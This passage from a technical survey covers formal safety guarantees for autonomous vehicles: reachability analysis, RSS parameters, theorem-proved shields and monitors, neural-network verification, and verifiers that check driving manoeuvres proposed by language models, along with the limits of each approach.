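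Kochdumper and colleagues name this exponential growth as a disadvantage, along with the need to compute a new backward set for every unsafe set. Unsafe sets change constantly in traffic. The computation their forward algorithm needs grows with the fifth power of the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions multiplies it by 32. Doubling the dimensions of the grid squares its number of values. The forward algorithm needs less computation partly because it covers only the current situation.

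### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and its parameters

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which uses worst-case formulas instead of computing reachable sets. RSS defines minimum distances along and across the road, and requires a specified response, such as braking, when a situation becomes dangerous. The minimum distance along the road extends the safe-distance formula by assuming that the ego vehicle accelerates as hard as it can until it responds.

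Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle can accelerate at 3 m/s² before it responds. The required distance then depends on three further parameters:

| Response time | Ego vehicle brakes at least at | Lead car brakes at most at | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 37 m |
| 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 77 m |
| 0.4 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 89 m |

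A formula is enough for motion along the road because an ego vehicle that can cope with the hardest braking ahead can also cope with gentler braking. Wang and Althoff point out that sideways motion has no such single worst case. In their example, a filter considered only hard braking within each lane. Its prediction was adequate for 0.4 s, but after one second it missed a car that was changing lanes. RSS covers sideways motion with its second distance, which requires more assumed limits.

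Critics object that the parameters determine the result. In the table, plausible values give distances from 37 to 89 m, so a car can satisfy RSS and still follow too closely for the road it is on. Defenders usually reply that every guarantee about traffic needs such limits, and that RSS states them openly so that regulators can set them. Pek and Althoff similarly argue that authorities could certify the parameters of their own method. They reject RSS because it lacks a formal specification and assumes that other drivers follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own guarantee also depends on other drivers following rules, though their prediction stops applying a rule to a driver who has broken it.

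The reply settles who should choose the numbers, but the numbers may still be wrong. Set-based prediction has the same problem. As Krasowski, Wang and Althoff write, limits that are too wide make the method hard to use, while ones that are too narrow make it unsafe because they leave out real behaviour. They suggest testing the limits against recorded traffic. A single recorded motion outside the predicted set shows that a limit is too narrow, but even if every recorded motion stays inside, a later driver may still brake harder than the limit allows.

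## Proofs checked by computer, and proofs about the neural network itself

A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions, such as a command to brake, with continuous motion. Its proofs can leave braking strength and reaction time as symbols, so one proof holds for every value that meets the stated conditions. The proofs also cover every instant of the motion, whereas the backup-horizon barrier covers only sampled instants. Engineers can derive a runtime monitor from the proved model. The monitor checks the policy's actions and can detect when traffic does something the model excludes.

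### A cruise controller in a theorem prover

Safety claims in KeYmaera X usually have the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Init describes the starting states, Ctrl describes the decisions the controller may make, and Plant contains the differential equations of motion. The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean that Safe holds after every possible run. The proof needs a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after each round of control and motion.

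*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives the invariant p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v² for adaptive cruise control, where p is the distance to the car ahead, v the closing speed and B the available braking. As with the barrier function for a stopped car, the braking distance v²/(2B) must not exceed the gap. The controller may always brake, but it may hold its speed only if enough distance to brake will remain at its next decision. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with B = 5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 s, braking takes 10 m and the gap shrinks by 1 m between decisions, so holding speed requires a gap of more than 11 m.

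Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a stronger result that allows the other car to change speed freely within its physical limits. Both cars drive in a single straight lane and never reverse. The ego vehicle decides at irregular times, but at least once every T seconds. Its braking force may vary but never falls below a guaranteed minimum.

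For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle can always brake at 5 m/s² or more, the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and T is 0.5 s. The theorem covers every starting gap of more than 15 m. The controller may always brake, but it needs a gap of more than 25 m to hold its speed and 29.4 m to accelerate at 2 m/s².

The safe-distance formula also gives 25 m with T as the reaction time, so the distances are not new. The theorem adds a guarantee that no collision happens at any instant, however long the drive, for all parameter values that satisfy a few inequalities. The proof has about 21,000 steps, which KeYmaera X checks in under a minute.

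A separate theorem covers a car behind the ego vehicle, where the fallback is to accelerate. Each theorem considers only one other car, so the two fallbacks can conflict when one car is close ahead and another is close behind, just as separate shields can conflict.

### From the proof to a monitor

A tool called ModelPlex turns the verified controller into a formula that relates the values before a decision to those after it. If the formula is true for the policy's decision, the safety proof covers that decision.

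Prebet and colleagues used the formula in two filters around a network trained in the simulator highway-env. One filter replaced rejected actions with braking, and the other chose the accepted action that the network rated highest. Behind a car that braked hard, the unfiltered network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. With either filter, it never crashed. Cars in the training traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn the right response.

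ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the model, which checks whether each observed change could have come from the model's equations. If a change could not have, the theorem no longer applies. In highway-env, changes failed this check so often that enforcing it strictly would have switched off the second filter in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and they had to widen the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. As a result, the absence of crashes with this filter is partly an empirical result.

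Prebet and colleagues had found another mismatch earlier. In the simulator's default configuration for the case study, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore accelerates to 15 m/s when the network outputs "brake". A proof about the written specification would not have applied to that car, so they trained their network with direct braking commands instead.

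### A shield that loosens as data arrive

A shield whose safety proof uses symbols still needs numerical values for them when the car drives, and conservative values make the shield more restrictive. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a shield safe for any correct bound on an unknown quantity, and use measurements to tighten the bound during operation. The proof must show that a tighter bound can only enlarge the set of safe states, since otherwise new information could leave the vehicle in a state without a verified action.

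The main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. Suppose its brakes deliver 1 m/s² on level track, and a downhill slope can reduce this by at most 0.4 m/s². Without measurements, only 0.6 m/s² is guaranteed, so the shield allows 750 m for a stop from 30 m/s.

Suppose a sensor measures the effect of the slope with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 m/s², and the shield is allowed to be wrong with probability 10⁻⁷. The upper bound is the measurement plus 5.2 standard deviations. A single reading of 0.05 m/s² gives a bound of 0.57 m/s², which is higher than the limit already known. The average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s². If that average is 0.05 m/s², the bound falls to 0.154 m/s² and the stopping distance to 532 m. This calculation assumes a constant slope. For a varying slope, the method adds an allowance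 that grows with the distance from each measurement.

Every such update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Feng and colleagues proved that the filtered system stays safe indefinitely with probability at least 1 minus the budget, whatever the policy does. A learned component can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not see their values, because it could then keep only the favourable ones. For a similar reason, the shield cannot reuse a measurement at a later control step.

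They tested the method on trains, a robot and an aircraft:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly line | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, irregular tracks and accurate sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, smoother tracks and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
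| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing. The budget was 10⁻³ in total for the first task and 10⁻⁷ per episode for the others, or at most 0.06% over 6,000 episodes. The shields increased training time by at most 15%. Of the 32 statements that needed proof, KeYmaera X could prove 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

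None of these vehicles was a road car, but one version of the train shield handles an unknown linear relation between commanded and actual acceleration, a problem that also occurs in cars with worn brakes. The theorem requires measurement noise to be independent between readings and to have a known distribution. A sensor that always reads 0.2 m/s² too low violates this, and averaging more readings does not remove the error. The theorem also requires any unknown that varies with position to change at a bounded rate, an assumption that would be hard to justify for road grip at the edge of a patch of ice.

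### Checking every decision of a network

The theorems above cover the filtered system. To prove that the policy is safe by itself, a verifier has to show that in every state satisfying the invariant, the network chooses an action the monitor would accept. By induction, the car then never leaves the invariant and needs no filter. The guarantee has no time limit, although the verifier checks only one decision at a time.

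Unlike the theorem, this check needs numbers for the vehicle's parameters because the network has fixed weights. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* sets both the braking and acceleration limits to 100 for its cruise-control network. In metres per second squared, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so a successful check would not apply to an ordinary car.

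When Prebet and colleagues tried to verify their highway network, the verifier took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose an unsafe action. They then trained a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where cars braked hard much more often. It had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs behind a braking car. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. The random tests had missed these states, so a filter would still be necessary.

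A few simulated crashes seemed to contradict the theorem, because the ego vehicle crashed even when it braked fully from a state that satisfied the invariant. The simulator's Euler steps caused these crashes. With ten steps per second, a simulated car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 41 m to stop instead of 40 m. The crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues made the steps smaller.

### Following a network through the closed loop

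Another method, which needs no invariant, starts with a set of states, bounds the network's output over that set, calculates where the car could be at the next decision, and repeats.

Suppose the gap d is between 40 and 42 m. One neuron computes max(0, d − 30), another computes max(0, d − 20), and the output is 0.2 times the first value minus 0.2 times the second. The first value lies between 10 and 12 and the second between 20 and 22, so bounding them separately puts the output between −2.4 and −1.6 m/s². The true output is always −2 m/s², because both neurons depend on the same d and its effects cancel. A car that decides ten times a second makes 50 decisions in five seconds, and such errors can grow with each decision until the computed set of possible states is too large to prove anything. Verification tools therefore track how values depend on each other, and often split the set of starting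 states into smaller pieces.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for such tools. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons. At the start, the lead car is between 79 and 100 m ahead, and each car's speed is known to within 0.2 m/s. The lead car then slows down gently, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². The property is that, for the next five seconds, the distance between the cars never falls below 10 m plus the distance the ego vehicle would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

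All four tools proved it. The table also shows their times for a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds, using two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

| Tool | Cruise control | Robot, ordinary training | Robot, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 135 s | 22 s |
| immrax | 0.12 s | No result | 33 s |
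| JuliaReach | 0.49 s | Not verified | 7.6 s |

Robust training updates the network on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. It made the robot's network much easier to verify, so the choice of training method can determine whether a proof is feasible. immrax was very fast on cruise control, but under the different assumption that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 s.

The cruise-control result is a proof about the policy itself, without a filter, but it covers only five seconds of driving. According to the benchmark's equations, the lead car is still travelling at about 23 m/s at the end of that time, so the proof does not cover an emergency stop. No benchmark in the competition concerns lane keeping. The closest is a simple car model that a network with 500 neurons steers to a goal within ten seconds. Three tools verified this in 7 to 11 s for starting positions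 within a 5 cm square.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The competition used the same benchmarks in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since.

### Why cameras and language models are harder

A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, about a thousand times as many inputs as the largest benchmark. Faster tools may reduce that problem, but they cannot supply the specification that a proof needs. For cruise control, "the gap is at least 42 m" is an inequality on one of the network's inputs, but no formula over pixels expresses "a pedestrian is present". A verifier can show that the output stays the same when every pixel of one photograph changes slightly, but changing the pedestrian's coat or moving the pedestrian two metres to the left produces an image far outside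 that range. A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how steering affects the next image.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, also note that failure is hard to define formally in complex environments. They train a classifier on images that a simulator has labelled as failures or not. A proof based on that classifier would show that the car avoids situations the classifier labels as failures, but not that it avoids people.

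Language models have both problems. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a safety filter from a language model with about a billion parameters. The filter reads a text description of the scene, encoded as 370 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The same scene can be described in many ways, and no formula defines them all. A filter such as the one from KeYmaera X avoids both problems because it checks only positions, speeds and the proposed action. But it has to assume that the positions and speeds are right, and in a car with cameras they come from another neural network.

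### Filters that are themselves neural networks

Since barrier functions are hard to construct by hand, many researchers train a neural network to act as one. Training uses recorded safe and unsafe states, and penalises the network for positive values in unsafe states, negative values in safe ones, and violations of the barrier condition along recorded motions. A low training error shows only that the network does well on the recorded states. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that the resulting filters lack the guarantees of verified ones.

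Engineers can sometimes verify the network afterwards. The verifier has to show that the barrier is negative in every collision state, and that an available action satisfies the barrier condition wherever the barrier is nonnegative. One method checks a grid of states and bounds how much the result can change between them. Suppose the margin by which the condition holds changes by at most 2 units per metre, and the grid points along a lane are 0.1 m apart. Every position is within 0.05 m of a grid point, so a margin of 0.1 units at each point is enough. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If engineers also learned the vehicle model from data, the proof applies only to the learned model.

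Without such a proof, the filter may be unreliable in states outside its training data, and it can lead the car into those states by changing the policy's actions. Repeatedly driving with the filter and retraining it can remove the mismatch between the training data and the states the car visits, but this is expensive and may involve real crashes. Tabbara and Sibai instead train the barrier to have lower values in states outside the data, so that the filter keeps the system near states in the data. This improved safety in four simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, but none involved traffic, and the method does not guarantee safety.

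Other filters learn the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability by using reinforcement learning to approximate the recursion. This avoids the grid but gives up the proof. Pandya and colleagues trained their language model this way to steer a simulated car around obstacles. It failed in 18.8% of drives, compared with 13.2% for a similar filter that had access to the true state of the scene. GPT-5, which they prompted to do the same job without further training, failed in 59.4%.

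The learned filter's main weakness was that it overestimated how often its fallback could recover. Of the proposed actions from which the fallback could not recover, the filter classified only 56% as unsafe.

### What calibration gives instead of a proof

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can give a probability bound for a learned filter without any knowledge of how the network works. Suppose engineers drive a filtered car 999 times and record the smallest clearance to any other road user on each drive. If the next drive comes from the same conditions, its clearance is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000. The chance that it is below the tenth-lowest recorded value is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. If that value is 0.4 m, the next drive has at least a 99% chance of staying at least 0.4 m from every other road user.

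This holds for any network and any distribution of clearances, but to bound the probability of a collision at one in a million, the engineers would need 999,999 calibration drives, all without a collision.

Like other statistical bounds, this one holds only for the conditions that produced the sample, so the engineers must recalibrate whenever they retrain the policy or adjust the filter. Even under the same conditions, the 99% is an average. If 5% of drives are at night and all the failures happen then, a failure rate of 1% overall means 20% at night.

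Engineers can also use conformal prediction to bound the error in the measurements that a verified filter receives. For example, the filter can subtract a bound on the error of a camera's distance estimates from the measured gap. But a 99% bound for a single image gives little assurance over a whole drive, because a filter that makes ten decisions a second uses 600 images a minute. Engineers should instead record the largest error on each calibration drive and set the bound by ranking those errors. The filter's theorem then applies to a new drive with probability at least 99%, if its other assumptions hold.

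## Language models that propose manoeuvres to a verifier

If a filter checks every action and always has a safe fallback, its safety proof does not depend on where the proposals come from. The theorem has the form "for every sequence of proposals, the filtered vehicle stays safe". This covers proposals from a well-trained policy, a language model that has hallucinated an empty lane, or an attacker trying to cause a crash. The filter rejects unsafe proposals, so the vehicle may make less progress but stays safe. Wang and Althoff tested an extreme case with random actions.

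Developers update language models often, so it is convenient if the verifier works the same way whichever model proposes the manoeuvres. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a supervisor for a race car's motion planner, and this supervisor works the same way whatever method the planner uses. Engineers can have the supervisor approved under ISO 26262, the usual functional-safety standard for cars, and keep changing the planner.

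Bad proposals can still greatly limit progress. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) considers robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and an instruction directly into actions. If the model keeps steering towards an obstacle, a barrier filter replaces each action with the nearest safe one. The robot may then stay safe but stuck at the edge of the obstacle forever, because no single correction takes it around. The paper's method keeps the barrier as a hard constraint and adds a preference for safe actions that lead past the obstacle.

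### What the argument requires

The verifier has to be correct, and its predictions have to contain whatever other road users really do.

The verifier has to finish its check in time, but the language model can be late because the car meanwhile continues on its stored plan. A late proposal is based on an old scene, so the verifier must check it against the latest measurements, not the ones in the prompt.

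The vehicle must have a fail-safe trajectory from the first moment of the drive. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that plans a manoeuvre to supply one as well, and a verifier checks it against the worst-case positions of other traffic. A language model might fail to supply a valid fail-safe trajectory, so a system built around one needs a separate planner to guarantee it.

### How SanDRA checks a suggestion

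SanDRA, a system by Lin and colleagues that verifies a ranked list of manoeuvres, meets these conditions in theory. In a table of 22 approaches that use language models for driving decisions, they mark only SanDRA as formally correct.

A program first fills sentence templates with the type of road, the weather, the ego vehicle's motion and its lanes. For each nearby road user, it adds the lane, distance, speed and time to collision. The prompt lists only the actions that the road layout allows, so it omits lane changes on a single-lane road. It may also include a passenger request such as "drive faster". The language model then returns its three best pairs of actions in a fixed format, with one speed action and one lane action in each pair.

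Each action has a formula in temporal logic, where **G** means "at every step", **F** means "at some step", and a is the acceleration in m/s².

| Action | Formula |
|---|---|
| Keep speed | **G**(\|a\| ≤ 0.2) |
| Accelerate | **G**(a > 0.2) |
| Decelerate | **G**(a < −0.2) |
| Stop | **FG**(standing still) |
| Follow lane | **G**(in current lane) |
| Change left or right | **FG**(in that adjacent lane) |

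**FG** means that the car meets the condition at some step and continues to meet it until the end of the horizon. The program joins the two formulas of a pair and can add traffic rules translated into logic.

The verifier then computes where the ego vehicle could go while satisfying the combined formula. It treats the vehicle as a point that can accelerate at up to 6 m/s² along the road and 4 m/s² across it, and removes every state that overlaps with the predicted position of another road user. The pair passes if some states remain at every step of the horizon. A trajectory planner can search within the remaining states, or a controller can carry out the action directly. In parallel, another planner computes a fail-safe trajectory, which gives the same inductive guarantee as other reachability filters.

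SanDRA uses set-based prediction to determine which states count as collisions, but it checks the traffic rules against the most likely motion of other vehicles. Its guarantee of obeying the rules is therefore weaker than its guarantee against collisions, because the rule guarantee can fail if another driver does something unexpected.

In one example, the ego vehicle was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s behind another car, and the passenger's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right lane. The reachable set for this pair of actions became empty after 2.4 s, when the car ahead blocked the rest of it. Keeping speed while moving right also failed. Slowing down in the current lane passed, even with set-based prediction, but failed when Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, because the ego vehicle was already too fast to keep a safe distance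 without braking abruptly. It then followed its fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3, both without further training and after fine-tuning on recordings of human drivers on German motorways. They did not use reinforcement learning, but the theorem covers all proposals, including those of a policy trained on rewards. Training affects only how often the verifier rejects a proposal. The same verifier could check the lane choices of LA-RL, which does train its language model by reinforcement learning.

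### Results on recorded and simulated traffic

For the first test, Lin and colleagues took 800 urban scenes from a dataset of recorded traffic. They replaced one vehicle in each scene with the ego vehicle and asked the language model for three action pairs. With GPT-4o, at least one pair passed in 99.8% of scenes, averaged over prompts for cautious driving, aggressive driving and no particular style. After fine-tuning, the first suggestion alone passed in more than 99% of scenes.

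The check in this test was easier than the one a car would need. The verifier used the recorded future motion of every other vehicle, ignored traffic rules, and looked one second ahead (25 steps of 0.04 s). The result also doesn't show how much the language model contributed, since many of the twelve possible pairs may be safe for one second in ordinary traffic.

In SanDRA, verification took 0.033 s on average, against 5.56 s for GPT-4o and 0.67 s for a small Qwen3 model on a local computer. At 20 m/s, a car travels 111 m in the time GPT-4o takes to respond. Checking all twelve pairs without a language model was faster than querying one. The verifier could therefore find a safe manoeuvre on its own, and the language model's role is to choose a sensible one.

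The second test used highway-env, the simulator in which Prebet and colleagues tested their cruise controller. It had three settings, with four or five lanes and different traffic densities. Lin and colleagues used ten random starting scenes in each setting and ran each scene three times. They compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that remembers past situations but has no formal verifier. The ranges cover results from the three settings.

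| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with an emergency action |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, no traffic rules | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, most-likely prediction, traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, no traffic rules | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction, traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% |

The verifier in the second row approved manoeuvres based on a forecast that every other vehicle would keep its speed. The car crashed in 17–27% of runs, although an emergency action was available, because braking no longer helped by the time the forecast had turned out to be wrong. In the lightest traffic, it crashed more often than DiLu, which crashed in 7% of runs.

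Adding traffic rules to the same forecast removed nearly all the crashes, probably because one of the rules is the safe distance, which already allows for sudden braking by the car ahead. With set-based prediction, there were no crashes even without the rules, and adding them mainly made the car slower. In the lightest traffic, it covered 86 m per run instead of 114 m.

Lin and colleagues explain that most scenes began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake hard for the first few steps and then catch up. The short starting gap also limited how well it could follow the traffic rules. Even with set-based prediction and the rules in the verifier, the car avoided both collisions and rule violations in only 20 to 21 of the 30 steps.

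### Gaps between SanDRA's tests and its proof

If the ego vehicle starts in a state with a verified fail-safe trajectory, the complete design would guarantee that it never causes a collision. The guarantee applies to the filtered system and assumes that other road users obey the relevant traffic rules and accelerate at no more than 12 m/s². The 100% results do not test this guarantee directly, because the simulated system differed in several ways from the one in the proof.

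A car that starts too close to the one ahead may have no fail-safe trajectory that works against every possible reaction. The induction then has no base case, so the theorem does not cover the run.

The simulated car also lacked the full fail-safe planner. Because highway-env has no emergency manoeuvre, Lin and colleagues strengthened its "slower" action so that it lowered the target speed by 15 m/s with a time constant of 0.6 s. If the car was at its target speed and responded in the usual exponential way, braking would begin at 15/0.6 = 25 m/s². That is about four times the limit in the verifier and two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Braking this hard can prevent crashes that a real car could not avoid.

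A further problem is that, as in Wang and Althoff's filter, a non-empty set does not prove that a real car can drive the manoeuvre. Even an exact set would show only that some version of the manoeuvre is safe. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, and the car ahead could be as close as 21 m from the ego vehicle's present position in two seconds. Accelerating at 0.3 m/s² takes the ego vehicle 20.6 m in that time, so "accelerate" passes, but accelerating at 2 m/s² takes it 24 m, far enough to hit the other car.

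A planner that stays inside the verified set avoids this second problem. But in the closed-loop test, Lin and colleagues mapped each approved pair to one of the simulator's five built-in actions, and the simulator determined how hard the car accelerated. With set-based prediction, the verifier also checked only the next 1.6 s. The car averaged about 19 m/s in light traffic and would need more than three seconds to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so passing the check did not show that the car could still stop.

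The timing was also unrealistic. The car made a new decision every 0.2 s, but GPT-4o took 28 times as long to answer on average, so the simulator must have paused for each answer. On a real road, a car with this model would spend most of its time following fail-safe trajectories.

Finally, the sample is small. Each run lasted six seconds, so the 180 runs with set-based prediction total 18 minutes of driving. After thirty independent runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence, and three repetitions of the same ten scenes are not fully independent. The other vehicles followed the intelligent driver model, a formula for smooth car-following, which rarely produces the extreme behaviour that set-based prediction is meant to cover.

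The high share of emergency actions also matters for safety, because a bad proposal affects only the car's progress as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. Set-based prediction usually leaves out tailgaters, and every needless emergency stop gives a tailgater another chance to hit the ego vehicle. The theorem still holds when a language model triggers many stops, but the car relies on the theorem's assumptions more often.

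### A shield around a language-driven robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) uses a shield to apply the same argument to a simulated four-legged robot. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that encode the gait, foot contacts, one of 16 speed levels, turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle, wind, battery and disturbances. The specification consists of rules such as "speed at most 3 on slippery ground" and "no galloping on steep slopes".

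Other rules concern sequences, such as slowing down after a period of high speed. As with the driving shields, a program computes the shield in advance, so the robot only looks up each correction in a table. The language models are never given the specification and cannot bypass the shield.

The test ran each of four versions of the robot through 120 scenarios of 20 simulated seconds. The table gives the total number of rule violations.

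| Source of the commands | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 495 | 0 |
| Language model | 560 | 0 |
| Language model that receives explanations of past corrections | 356 | 0 |

The explanations improved the planner without affecting the guarantee. In longer runs, they reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59%. Rodríguez and Sánchez also tried commands that made no sense for a robot, such as "Show us how nervous you are". These led to 123 unsafe actions without the shield and none with it. The shield again slowed progress, reducing the average speed from 11.0 to 7.1.

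Their shield took about 0.1 ms per step. They report 3.6 ms for the language model, about 1/1,500 of the time GPT-4o took in SanDRA. That figure is hard to reconcile with a large model giving one full answer at every step.

The zeros follow from the setup, because most of the rules restrict the robot's own commands and the simulator supplies exactly the discrete readings that the shield expects. For example, the specification allows the slope to change by at most two levels per step, and the simulated slope never changes faster. The runs therefore confirm that the program implements the shield correctly, but not that a robot that obeys the rules stays upright. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that a small finite model cannot capture terrain and foot contact faithfully, and they name sensor noise and the coarse readings as problems to solve before they use a real robot.

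A driving shield has a harder task because "no collision" depends partly on what other people do next, while "speed at most 3 on slippery ground" depends only on the robot's command and the ground beneath it.

### Commit2Drive: consistency without enforcement

Many vision-language-action models for driving output both a decision in words and a trajectory, and the two often conflict. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a run in which an earlier model, MindDrive, hit a pedestrian after repeatedly outputting a decision to hold a slow or moderate speed while its planned trajectory accelerated. In the paper's tests, MindDrive's speed decision contradicted its planned trajectory in 83.5% of frames.

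Commit2Drive states one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as "stop within 16 m". A planner network then receives the decision and produces the trajectory. To make the planner follow the decision, Zhang and colleagues trained it on several decisions for each scene, each with its own trajectory. With only one decision per scene, the planner could learn to copy the human driver from the scene alone, without using the decision.

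The paper's mathematical formulation requires the trajectory to match the decision exactly, but training only penalises mismatches, and nothing enforces the match when the model drives. The paper describes the consistency as "learned and not guaranteed". On ten test routes, the planned trajectory contradicted the stated decision in 1.8% of frames.

A check that the trajectory matches the stated decision would be easy to add, because a simple rule can derive the decision from the trajectory. For example, if the planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 m/s, the decision is "stop". Zhang and colleagues mention this option but did not use it in their results. Even if the match were enforced, the car could still depart from the stated decision afterwards, because the model makes a new plan at every step. The motion the car finally carried out differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of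 frames.

The full model completed 55.9% of 220 simulated routes successfully. Even perfect consistency between a driving model's reasoning and its trajectory would only mean that the car drives as the reasoning describes, which may be dangerous. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which presents a runtime monitor for mismatches between the two, therefore labels consistency and safety separately in its 150 test cases.

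Zhang and colleagues also let hand-written rules take over the decision at red lights and when a collision was close. This resembles a safety filter, but the rules act before the planner network. The network's trajectory almost always follows a stop command from the rules, but a guarantee requires a check after the last learned component. On the ten routes, switching the rules on lowered the driving score slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

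### Other driving models with a runtime check

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that barrier filters are already used with vision-language-action models that control robot arms. Several driving systems from 2026 also combine a language model with a runtime check, but their checks lack a proof of the kind SanDRA relies on. For example, *GuardAD* (2026) presents a logic-based safeguard that reduces unsafe decisions, which is a weaker claim than ruling them out.

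*Steins;Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) addresses the delay in a language model's answers. The model chooses among several simulated futures ahead of time. Its choice comes with an expiry time, a fallback action and conditions for cancelling it, such as a time to collision below 2 s. A faster program checks these conditions at every step. A call to GPT-5.4 mini took about 4 s, so its answer was about 3 s late when plans expired after 1 s and arrived just in time when they expired after 4 s.

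None of the ten test runs at each setting ended in a collision. Qiu and Schotten give a 95% interval of 72–100% for the collision-free rate, and do not claim to have shown better safety. Their fallback comes from a scoring formula, and thresholds of this kind can trigger too late. For example, at a closing speed of 30 m/s, a vehicle 2 s from collision has a gap of 60 m but needs 75 m to stop at 6 m/s².

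An unverified monitor can even do harm, because nobody has shown that the actions it substitutes are safe. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a driving model by giving it clearer descriptions of the scene, then added a monitor for when the car was heading in the wrong direction. The monitor never detected a conflict in the tests, but it limited the car's controls in the background, which cut short some evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score.

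### When the language model sets the filter's limits

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to assess driving conditions rather than propose manoeuvres. Every two seconds, the model classifies the road in the camera image as dry, wet or snowy and judges visibility. A table converts the road surface into a friction value of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. A filter based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses this value to limit speed, steering and following distance, and a conventional controller drives within those limits.

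Having a language model set the friction value addresses a weakness of fixed parameters, since limits for dry asphalt are dangerous on snow. Yang and colleagues simulated a lead car that braked hard to a stop. On snow, a controller whose filter always assumed a dry road succeeded in 9 of 18 runs. When the language model set the friction value, all 18 runs on snow succeeded, as did all 36 runs on dry and wet roads.

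But the proof now depends on the language model's output, so the model's mistakes are no longer harmless. If it classifies a snowy road as dry, the filter assumes that the car can stop from 20 m/s in 25 m, when it needs 102 m. Such an error could cause failures like those in the runs with the fixed filter. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at classifying the surface in test images from 84.5% to 99.4%. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the snow was a texture laid over the road.

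Even a correct classification can break the guarantee when the road surface changes. If the road turns from dry to snowy, the required gap at 20 m/s grows by about 76 m in one update. A car following at the proper distance for dry asphalt then has no action that meets the new limit, so the filter loses recursive feasibility when grip is lowest. The update may also be late, because a car at 90 km/h covers 50 m in the two seconds between classifications. To restore the guarantee, the filter would have to assume snow until a reliable measurement ruled it out, as the adaptive train shield does with an unknown slope, and the car would have to drive more slowly on dry roads.

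## Traffic rules and instructions translated from language into formal constraints

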